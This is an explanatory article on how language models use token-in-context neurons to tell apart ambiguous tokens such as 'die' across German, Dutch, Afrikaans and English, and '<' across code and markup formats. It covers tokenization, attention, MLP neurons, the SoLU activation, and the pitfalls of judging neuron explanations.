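# Language-specific and context-specific neurons: how language models tell apart the same token in different languages and formats

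## Why must a language model work out which language or format a token is in?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible continuation is. It contains many thousands of small computing units called neurons. Some neurons are active only in text of one language or format. Others respond to one particular word or symbol, and only when it appears in one language or format. The usual example is "die", an article in German and a verb in English. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and for the symbol "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup. These neurons were in experimental models, now old, that the AI company Anthropic had trained.

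Training can produce language-specific neurons because text enters a model with no label for its language. A word spelled the same in two languages starts with the same representation in both, so the network has to infer the language from the surrounding text.

### Tokens and the shared vocabulary

A language model takes in text as tokens. A token can be a whole word or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, a smaller piece of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list.

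A common way to build the list is byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this as many times as the designer chooses. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first few merges produce "low" and a word-final "er", so the unseen word "lower" becomes two tokens.

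The procedure depends only on which characters appear next to each other. Sennrich and his co-authors could run it separately on each language of a translation pair, or once on the combined text, which they called joint encoding. With joint encoding, a name would split the same way in both languages, but any string of letters that is frequent in the combined text also gets a single vocabulary entry, whichever language it came from. Multilingual language models commonly use one vocabulary for all their text, including program code, so "die" has the same entry in German and English.

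Spacing and capitals change the token. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, "Hello" is token 15496 and " Hello" with a space in front is token 18435, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page. The blogger nostalgebraist gives more examples in *bpe blues* and concludes that GPT-2's vocabulary contains several copies of English. In the middle of a sentence, " farther" is one token, but " Farther" at the start of a sentence is split into " F", "art" and "her". Similarly, "die", " die" and "Die" can be three different tokens.

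Capitalization and spacing happen to remove a little of the ambiguity. A capital "Die" is common in German, where it opens many sentences, and uncommon in English. Python programmers usually put a space before "<", while a line of a chat log can begin with it. But most of the ambiguity is in the lowercase " die" of running text, which looks the same in both languages.

### One vector for every use

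A network computes with numbers, so a language model first turns each token into a vector. The model stores these vectors in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The model looks up a token's row, called its embedding, using only the token's number in the vocabulary. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text, but this vector carries no information about language.

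Training adjusts the numbers in the table, so the row for " die" reflects all the uses of the word in the training data combined. The row is fixed after training, so the model starts from the same 768 numbers in each "die" example below. The same is true of "<" wherever the tokenizer produces the same token.

| Text up to the token | What the token does | What tends to come next |
|---|---|---|
| German: "Ich sehe die" | article, "the", before a feminine or plural noun | an adjective or a capitalised noun: " Frau", " Kinder" |
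| Dutch: "Ik ken die" | demonstrative, "that" or "those" | a noun without a capital: " man", " mensen" |
| Dutch: "de man die" | relative pronoun, "who" | the rest of a clause: " daar", " niet" |
| Afrikaans: "Ek sien die" | article, "the", before any noun | " man", " huis" |
| English: "They will die" | verb | " of", " in", a full stop |
| Python: `if x <` | comparison, "less than" | a number or the name of a variable |
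| IRC log: `<` at the start of a line | opens the speaker's name | a nickname, often one from earlier in the log |
| HTML: `<` | opens a tag | a tag name such as `p` or `div`, or a slash |

IRC is an old text-chat system whose logs commonly print each speaker's name in angle brackets before the message. HTML, the markup language of web pages, and the closely related XML also write their tags in angle brackets.

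Some rows are more alike than others. A German noun and an English preposition have almost nothing in common as continuations. Dutch and Afrikaans are much closer. For example, "die man" means "that man" in Dutch and "the man" in Afrikaans. But a word like "huis" (house) takes "die" in Afrikaans and "dat" in Dutch. The spelling of later words can also differ, as in Dutch "school" and Afrikaans "skool".

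### What prediction gains from the difference

Nobody tells the model during training which language it is reading. The training task is to predict the next token, over and over, from the tokens before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

$$P(\text{text}) = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_n$$

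where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the token in place $k$ once it has read all the tokens before it.

Training raises this product for the texts in the training data. Equivalently, it lowers the loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a "zero-layer" transformer, which uses only the current token to predict the next one. It turns the current token's embedding directly into scores for the next token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token across all its training data. After " die", it has to give a single list of predictions that mixes German nouns and English prepositions in proportion to how much of each language was in that data.

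An example with invented numbers shows how much identifying the language can reduce a model's loss. Suppose that half of all occurrences of " die" are German and half are English, that " Frau" follows 1% of the German ones and none of the English, and that " of" follows 10% of the English ones and none of the German. After " die", the zero-layer model always gives " Frau" a probability of 0.5% and " of" 5%. A model that has identified the language gives " Frau" 1% in German and " of" 10% in English. These probabilities are twice as high, so the loss on either token falls by ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm). If the two languages shared no continuations, the loss would fall by this much after every " die". With four equally common contexts that shared no continuations, it would fall by ln 4, about 1.39 nats. For this one word, these reductions would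 be large compared with the total loss of the models in *Softmax Linear Units*, which was between 1.6 and 3 nats.

The actual improvement in prediction is smaller, because continuations overlap between languages, especially between Dutch and Afrikaans. But "die" is among the most frequent words in both German and Afrikaans, so even a modest improvement per occurrence adds up over a training run. The same argument applies to "<", since a list that mixes variable names, nicknames and HTML tags is a poor prediction in all three formats.

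The loss rewards any internal arrangement that uses the language to better predict the next token, so the model doesn't necessarily need a neuron for "die in German". Whether models form such neurons is an empirical question.

### How context reaches a token

The language models discussed here are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage and colleagues, 2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless a layer in between removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the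 stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

Each layer has two parts, and they do their work one after the other. The first is attention, which consists of several attention heads running side by side. At position $i$, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, W r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head works out the weights by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at the positions up to and including it. In effect it chooses which tokens to draw on, takes some information from their streams, and adds it to the stream at the current position. In "Ich sehe die", a head at " die" can draw on "Ich" and " sehe", and whatever in their vectors marks them as German can then enter the vector for " die".

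Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. If it moves no information from other tokens to " die", the later layers can use only the token's embedding, and (position aside) their output for " die" will be the same in German as in English.

The sum also runs only over earlier positions. When "die" is the first word of a text, the model has no earlier words to attend to and can do little better than the blended list. If the next word is " Frau", the language is clear from that point on, but the vector at "die" doesn't change.

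An attention head is limited in how it can combine an earlier word with the present one. Elhage and colleagues found an example of this in small models with only attention layers. A head that made "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", also wrongly made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The present token affects how strongly the head draws on "keep", and "keep" affects which next tokens the head makes more likely, but a single head has no good way of making that choice of next tokens depend on both words at once. Layers that apply a non-linear function to the combined vector are less restricted.

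### The MLP neuron

The second part of each layer is such a function. It goes by the name of feed-forward layer or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), and it consists of neurons that all read the same residual stream. For a single neuron,

$$\text{output} = w_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{act}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot r + b)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream at one position, after attention has added to it. The vector $w_{\text{in}}$ has one weight for each dimension of $r$, and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot r$ is the weighted sum. It is large when $r$ points in roughly the same direction as $w_{\text{in}}$, so one can think of $w_{\text{in}}$ as the pattern to which the neuron responds. The number $b$, the bias, shifts the threshold. (Several recent models leave biases out, and Ferrando and colleagues drop them from their equations too. A fixed dimension of the stream can do the same job.)

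The neuron next applies the non-linear function act to this sum. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so −0.3 becomes 0 and 1.2 stays 1.2. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. The neuron then multiplies its second vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these products over all its neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers.

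### Features, and why neurons rarely match them one to one

Researchers hope to find features in these activations. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for properties of the input that a human can interpret, such as "this text is German" or "this number counts people". The definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer three working definitions without committing to any, though they wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that a large enough model would represent with its own neuron.

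A model can represent a feature as a direction in its activation space, and that direction need not line up with any single neuron. One could rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. But a rotation inside the MLP would change the result, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, which is a reason to look at neurons first.

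Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues mention one in an image model that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, and they found polysemanticity especially severe in language models.

According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Each active feature then also registers weakly as some of the others, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, when features were often active, the more important ones got separate directions and the rest got none. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them. A feature like "die in German" is absent from nearly every token of a mostly English training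 set, so it is a plausible candidate for superposition.

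## What was seen in the neurons for "die" and "&lt;"?

Three years before the Anthropic work, Google researchers found that a language model separates the meanings of "die". *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. BERT reads a whole sentence at once rather than writing text from left to right, so the vector at one token can draw on the words after it as well as those before it.

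For a chosen word, the group's program picked 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, ran each one through the 12-layer version of BERT, and kept the vector at that word from one layer. The UMAP algorithm then plotted the 1,000 vectors as dots on a plane, with similar vectors near each other. For "die", the dots formed three well-separated clusters, which the group matched to three meanings. In one cluster, the sentences were about people dying, and the dots were roughly ordered by how many people died. The group describes only this cluster in its text. The other two were probably the noun (a cube for games, or a tool for stamping metal) and the German article, which appears in English Wikipedia in names and titles. Elhage and colleagues later cited the plot as related to their own language neurons, which fits that guess.

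Clusters in a plot can mislead, so the Google group also ran a numerical test on many ambiguous words. They averaged BERT's vectors for each known sense of a word and assigned every new occurrence to the nearest average. This method had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy lowered by both misses and false alarms) of 71.1 out of 100, against 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. The group also reported in accompanying notes, *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, that the vectors for some words separate by meaning in earlier layers than others. After one layer, the vectors for "happy" were still grouped only by the word's position in the sentence, while those for "class" had already split by meaning.

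So context can affect the representation of an ambiguous word very early in the network. But a cluster describes whole vectors of 768 numbers, and it doesn't show which parts of the network separated the vectors.

### One neuron for each context

Elhage and colleagues reported three "die" neurons in *Softmax Linear Units*, all of them MLP neurons in the early layers of their larger models. Each fires on "die" in only one of German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fires on "die" in English. They are token-in-context neurons, meaning that each is active on one token in only one language or format.

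No single neuron here distinguishes all the languages in which "die" appears. If the German neuron is inactive, the text could be Dutch, Afrikaans or English, and a later layer would have to use the other neurons to tell them apart. The paper reports no neuron for "die" in English. This is a guess, but the model may not need one, because with mostly English training data the embedding alone already points towards the verb.

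There is less published evidence for the "<" neurons (for Python, IRC, and XML or HTML) than for the "die" neurons, because the authors describe them in a single sentence and show a figure only for "die". They don't say which model either example came from, only that their examples came from a mix of models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers.

The researchers call this kind of early-layer work "de-tokenization", which means turning the tokenizer's arbitrary pieces into something closer to words with meanings. Another early neuron joins two tokens into one word by firing at "ing" when it completes "Trending". The "die" neurons instead divide one token into several words. The researchers found the reverse process late in the network. A neuron in the last layer fires at "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model spell out "stragglers" one token at a time.

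### The SoLU activation function

Before this project the authors had made almost no progress with early-layer neurons, and they credit the change to a new activation function. Transformers of the time often used one called GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. GeLU treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax across the layer:

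$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the weighted sum that arrives at neuron $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons in the layer (in the largest models, over a block of them). The fraction is neuron $i$'s share. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. The paper gives three examples for a layer with four neurons. Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 come out as roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, because each strong neuron gets a share of just under half and each weak one gets about 2%. A neuron with an input of 4 keeps nearly all of it if the other three inputs are 0. If all four inputs are 1, each shrinks to a quarter.

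SoLU shrinks an input spread across several neurons more than an equally strong input concentrated on one. The vectors (2,2,2,2) and (4,0,0,0) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into (0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5), which is only about a quarter as long as its output for the second. This pushes training toward putting a feature that needs a large output on one neuron rather than several. If the same pressure acted on "die in German", it would favour a dedicated neuron over a faint pattern across many.

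On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, as the superposition hypothesis would predict if they had lost room for overlapping features. With a LayerNorm added after the SoLU to rescale its output vector to a standard spread, they performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

### The rating study

"Softmax Linear Units" used a blinded comparison to test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand. It compared models of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), each trained with and without SoLU. The comparison used 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model, 600 in all.

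Three of the authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, they had one to two minutes and saw about 20 snippets of text in which it fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "the word 'apple'" or "any phrase about music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. With 240 neurons of each type across these four sizes, that gap is far too wide to put down to chance. In the 64-layer models the figures were 33% and 42%, or 20 and 25 out of 60 neurons, a difference that chance could easily produce. The authors did not know why the largest model gained so little, but suggested that its neurons might represent more sophisticated ideas, which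 raters would not be able to recognise in two minutes.

The size of the effect also depended on the rater. One of the three was stricter and found about 20% against 60%, while the other two found about 40% against 60%. SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole effect, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU fell about halfway between the two models being compared.

These percentages describe randomly chosen neurons, so they are not evidence for the "die" and "<" findings. The authors found those while browsing, in an exploration they call neither rigorous nor systematic. They did not compare it with ordinary models, and they don't report how many neurons they looked at before finding the examples. They also say they are not highly confident in their theories of most neurons. The rating study makes it believable that a SoLU model contains many neurons with a clean pattern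 in their strongest firings, but the "die" neurons were picked as examples because their pattern was clean.

The evidence is better for a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on base64, an encoding that turns data into long strings of mixed letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. With only one layer, a neuron affects only the scores for the next token, so its effect can be read directly from its weights. The base64 neuron raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, which matches the kind of text it fires on. The "die" neurons are near the bottom of much deeper models, where dozens of later layers can rework their output, and no comparable check was reported for them.

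### Neuron splitting and the family "token X in language Y"

Elhage and colleagues noticed that one neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to correspond to several in a larger one, which they call neuron splitting. A smaller model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers (base 16, common in computing), while a larger one had neurons for particular characters in these numbers, such as "3". Another neuron responded to any token that looks English but is German in context. A larger model instead had neurons for individual tokens, including one for "die" in German.

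"Splitting" here describes a difference between separately trained models, whose neurons the researchers matched by what they seemed to respond to. The observation still suggests why a model would dedicate a neuron to a single German word. A model with few neurons can register only that the current token doesn't have its usual English meaning. A model with more neurons can also register which German word it is, which helps far more in predicting the next token. Researchers later saw similar splitting in sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features.

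The authors also write that a significant number of early neurons have the form "token X in language Y", and propose treating them as one family in which only X and Y vary. The idea comes from image models, where many neurons detect the same curve at different angles, and grouping neurons into families can make the network's wiring up to 50 times simpler to describe. If language neurons formed such a family, understanding how a model builds "die in German" might also explain "die in Dutch" and many others.

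This is a hypothesis about a pattern, and the authors say they did not investigate it in detail. They don't report how many of these neurons they found, or which words and languages they covered. It would matter, for instance, whether the family includes only frequent words like "die" or also rarer ones such as "Gift", German for "poison".

### What the strongest firings leave out

Anyone who claims that a neuron detects "die" in German is claiming two things, and one can measure each of them. Specificity is how often the pattern is present when the neuron fires. Sensitivity is how often the neuron fires when the pattern is present. (Papers on neurons often call these "precision" and "recall", but they do not agree on which is which.)

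*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses an invented example to show why an explanation should be tested for both specificity and sensitivity. An image neuron fires only on pets, and the test pictures include two dogs, one cat and three animals that are not pets. The explanation "animal" is too broad, but it has perfect specificity because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Its sensitivity is only 50%, because the neuron fires on half of the animals. The explanation "dog" is too narrow, but it has perfect sensitivity because the neuron fires on both dogs. Its specificity is 67%, because the neuron also fires on the cat. Only "pet" scores well on both measures.

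The raters in the SoLU study saw only texts in which the neuron fired strongly, so they could judge only how specific it was when it fired strongly. They did not see texts in which the pattern was present but the neuron stayed silent, unless this happened within the same snippet. If a neuron fired at German "die" only before plural nouns, every highlighted token would be a German "die", and a rater with two minutes would write down "die in German" and miss the restriction to plural nouns. Elhage and colleagues point out this risk.

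They also have no evidence that a clean pattern continues into the weaker firings. After publication, they added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made this look less likely, at least in models designed to have clean large activations, as SoLU models are.

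### The interpretability illusion

A neuron can also look clean because the texts are too similar. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of English Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence they kept one vector from the last layer, at a marker token that BERT places at the start of its input. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in this vector.

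Neuron 221 had a convincing but different meaning in every collection where it was described. Among the Quora questions, it activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

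To test whether this was typical, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they could find. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, and some held random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
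|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A single neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. More worryingly, random directions showed patterns just as often as neurons did, so a shared theme in a neuron's top sentences doesn't show that the model uses that neuron as a unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT's space is arranged. Sentences with similar meanings sit close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to come from a few tight groups. Each collection also fills its own region of the space, so different groups are at the edge each time, and people readily find patterns in them.

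The lesson about narrow data also applies to the "die" neurons, although the numbers in BERT's output vector are coordinates of the residual stream and so are less likely than MLP neurons to be meaningful units. In a corpus with German but no Dutch or Afrikaans, a neuron for "die" as an article or demonstrative in any of the three languages would look the same as a neuron for "die" in German. Elhage and colleagues report that their neurons don't activate in the other languages, which is evidence against this mistake, though they don't say how many sentences they checked.

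*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a varied corpus reduces the risk of this illusion. It studies neurons that each raise the probability of one particular next token. The texts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus built from many sources. But the paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Token-in-context neurons do this by definition, so a varied corpus helps with them only if it contains enough text in the other languages or formats where the token appears.

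### How often good-looking explanations fail

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both specificity and sensitivity for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with ordinary activation functions. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write and score short explanations for about 300,000 of the model's neurons. Huang and colleagues picked 300 of these explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores, 0.8 or higher.

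To test sensitivity, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence, then recorded whether the neuron fired. To test specificity, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether those fitted the explanation. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that should have activated them, and only 50% of the strings on which they fired matched the explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on an instance of "Wednesday" but not on one of "Thursday".

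Huang and colleagues also show how such explanations could have earned high scores. The GPT-4 score for each neuron was based on ten texts, five with the strongest firings and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only at "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the test can detect the mistake only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance is about 0.5%. The same problem would affect "die" in a mostly English corpus, because five random texts will almost never include a Dutch or Afrikaans sentence that could refute the explanation.

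They then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should change to 2001. They found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected. Even in the first layer, where small groups of neurons had the clearest effects, they had to replace the activations of hundreds of neurons to change the answer this way.

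None of this refutes the findings about the "die" neurons. The GPT-2 explanations were machine-generated, many were vague, and the model had no SoLU to push features onto single neurons. But these explanations were the top 0.6% by their own score, and they still failed on specificity about half the time. An explanation based mainly on a neuron's strongest firings deserves considerable doubt until someone has looked for counterexamples.

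### Hidden features after the LayerNorm

A further problem with SoLU models is that each neuron's activation was inspected after the SoLU but before the added LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives the values after the LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any overall shrinking. For example, (2,0,2,0) and (0.2,0,0.2,0) both become (1,−1,1,−1). If SoLU has shrunk a pattern spread over many neurons, LayerNorm makes it large again.

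Elhage and colleagues suspect that the models therefore have two tiers of features. Some features are represented by single neurons and dominate whenever they are active. Others are spread across many neurons, look negligible before the LayerNorm, and take effect when no single neuron is strongly active.

One of the authors checked this on a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He judged whether each of about a thousand examples fitted that description, taking examples from before and after the LayerNorm and across the range of activation strengths. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm, mostly among the weak activations. The check was informal, and he knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from, but the authors thought the difference was too striking to be due to chance.

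A "die in German" neuron could have the same flaw. It might appear to respond only to German "die" in every text a researcher looks at and still help to represent several unrelated features at low strength. In that case, the claim that the neuron does nothing else would be wrong, even though it does fire strongly at German "die".

### A convincing test of "die in German"

A proper test would start with a few hundred natural sentences each in German, Dutch, Afrikaans and English, all containing the identical token " die" and matched by topic, source and length. Translating one set of sentences into the other languages would not work, because the ordinary Dutch article is "de" and most translations would lose "die". Only the text before "die" needs matching, since a left-to-right model processes "die" without access to the text after it.

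The sentences should also distinguish the explanation that the neuron responds to "die" in German from others that could produce the same top examples. For example, it might be a context neuron, which is active throughout text of a given kind, whatever the token. The table gives the predictions of four possible explanations.

| Token and text | "Die" in German | Any German text | "Die" in any language | "Die" before a noun, in any language |
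|---|---|---|---|---|
| " die" in "Ich sehe die Frau" | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| " sehe" in the same sentence | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| second " die" in "die Frau, die dort steht" ("the woman who is standing there") | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| " die" in Dutch "Ik ken die man" | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| " die" in Afrikaans "Ek sien die man" | silent | silent | fires | fires |
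| " die" in English "They will die" | silent | silent | fires | silent |

Matched sentences work well for measuring sensitivity, but they overstate specificity because German "die" is far more common in them than in ordinary text. Suppose it makes up one in 100,000 tokens of a mostly English corpus. In ten million tokens it occurs 100 times, and a neuron with 90% sensitivity fires on 90 of those occurrences. If the neuron also fires on one in 100,000 of the other tokens, that adds about 100 false alarms, so its specificity is only 47% (90 of about 190 activations). The test therefore also needs a large sample of ordinary text, with specificity calculated separately for strong, medium and weak activations. In a SoLU model, one would do this both before and after the LayerNorm.

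Mixed text would make the test harder. Coenen and colleagues used "and" to join pairs of sentences containing the same word in different senses. In BERT's last layer, this raised the share of words whose vectors lay closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%. Similarly, a German sentence after a page of English would show whether a "die" neuron responds to the language of the sentence or of the whole document.

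Showing that the neuron affects the model's predictions would still require an ablation test, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or its average and compares the predictions before and after. German nouns should become less likely after German "die", while predictions after "die" in the other three languages should hardly change.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the "die" or "<" neurons in a publicly downloadable model. An obvious place to look is Neuroscope, a website by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *Softmax Linear Units*. It shows the 20 texts that most activate each neuron in a range of public models, some of which use SoLU. One of these neurons may well respond to "die" in German. But its page would offer the same kind of evidence as the original paper, and somebody would still have to run the matched sentences through the model.

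## How can a neuron respond to a token in only one context?

A neuron that responds to "die" only in German text needs information about both the token and the language. The token's identity enters the residual stream through the embedding, while evidence about the language has to come through attention. Since attention runs before the MLP, both can be in the neuron's input, even in the first layer.

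Leaving aside position and the output of earlier MLPs, the stream at " die" is $r = e + c$, where $e$ is the embedding and $c$ is what the attention heads have added. The neuron takes a weighted sum of $r$, so its input splits into two parts and a bias:

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot r + b = \underbrace{w_{\text{in}} \cdot e}_{\text{token}} + \underbrace{w_{\text{in}} \cdot c}_{\text{context}} + b$$

The token part is the same wherever " die" appears, and the context part can be nearly the same at every token of a German passage. Only the combination of the two is specific to " die" in German, and the threshold turns that combination into a separate signal.

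### A threshold that one part alone can't reach

Suppose the token part is 1 for " die" and 0 for other tokens, the context part is 1 in German text and 0 in English text, and the bias is −1.5. With the ReLU function, the neuron computes

$$\text{activation} = \text{ReLU}(\text{token} + \text{context} - 1.5)$$

| Token and text | Token part | Context part | Sum with the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
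| " die" in German | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| " die" in English | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| " Haus" in German | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| " house" in English | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron works as a logical AND. With these numbers, any bias between −1 and −2 would work, but in a real network both parts vary, and a bias of −1.5 allows for this by leaving a margin of 0.5 on either side.

To stay inactive in Dutch as well, the neuron needs a context part that is low in Dutch text. Words such as "in" and "hier" occur in both German and Dutch, so if the context part only added up German-looking words, it would also rise in Dutch text. The neuron's weights can prevent this by counting typical Dutch words such as "het" and "een" as evidence against German.

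The neuron can fail when the context gives little evidence of the language, as is often the case near the start of a text. For example, in a text that opens "In Berlin war die Mauer" ("In Berlin the wall was"), the first four words all exist in English too. If the context part has reached only 0.4 at " die", the sum is 1 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the activation is 0 even though this "die" is German. A sentence later, after more German words, the neuron would activate on the next "die".

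With a bias of −1.2, the neuron would have responded to the first one too, with an activation of 0.2. But in plainly German text, any token with a token part above 0.2 would then activate it. The token part of " der" or " Die" might well be that high, since their embeddings are probably similar to that of " die". With the same evidence, a lower threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

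### Why adding the two parts is not enough

A model could also do without the neuron and let the token part and the context part each directly change the next-token scores, called logits. Raising a token's logit by 1, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Here are invented logits for " Frau" as the next token. (The word "und" does turn up in English text, in phrases like "Sturm und Drang".)

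| Language of the text | After " die" | After " und" |
|---|---|---|
| German | 6 | 2 |
| English | 0 | 0 |

An additive rule scores " Frau" by adding a fixed effect for the token before it and a fixed effect for the language. In English, " Frau" scores 0 after both " die" and " und", so the two tokens must have the same effect. After " und", switching from English to German adds 2. The rule therefore predicts a score of 2 after German " die", but the correct score is 6. The extra 4, which multiplies the odds of " Frau" by about 55, must come from something that depends on the token and the language together.

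Even the additive rule with the smallest squared error is off by 1 in all four entries. It gives 5 and 3 in the German row and 1 and −1 in the English row.

The AND neuron fixes this. Its activation is 0.5 after German " die" and 0 in the other three cases. If its output vector raises the logit of " Frau" by 8 per unit of activation, the neuron adds 4 to that logit after German " die", where the additive rule falls short, and nothing in the other cases. The neuron doesn't activate in "In Berlin war die", so the model doesn't get this boost there.

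### When an additive rule would do

If " Frau" also scored 2 after German " die", the additive rule would be exact and the neuron would not be needed. Nor is such a neuron needed for a token that almost never occurs outside one language, such as German " nicht", because its embedding already implies the language.

The table of invented logits also makes the conjunction look more necessary for German and English than it may be. The table gives " Frau" a score of 0 after both English tokens, but training rewards good probabilities, and many different logits give nearly the same ones. Suppose an additive rule gives " Frau" the correct scores of 6 and 2 in the German row, and −6 and −10 in the English row. The two English scores differ by 4 when they should be equal, but next to an English word with a score of 5, both make " Frau" practically impossible. So a signal that strongly raises all German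 words and lowers all English ones can mostly replace the conjunction. The embedding of " die" on its own favours both German nouns and English prepositions, and the language signal raises the nouns and lowers the prepositions.

Adding separate effects for the previous token and the language doesn't work when the same next word is common in both languages. Afrikaans uses "die huis" for "the house", while Dutch needs "dat huis" or "het huis", but "groot huis" ("big house") is normal in both. Suppose " huis" should score 5 after " groot" in either language and 5 after Afrikaans " die", but 0 after Dutch " die". Because the scores after " groot" are equal, the language effect on " huis" must be zero, so an additive rule also predicts 5 after Dutch " die". Lowering the score of " huis" throughout Dutch text would make it too low after " groot".

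By this argument, a neuron for " die" in one particular language is most useful for telling apart close relatives like Dutch and Afrikaans, even though knowing the language improves prediction less there overall. The same applies to the symbol "<", because a `p` after it can be a paragraph tag in HTML or a variable in Python. The published examples also include a German neuron alongside the Dutch and Afrikaans ones, which is a bit surprising given this argument, but the model may have had to distinguish German from those two languages as well as from English.

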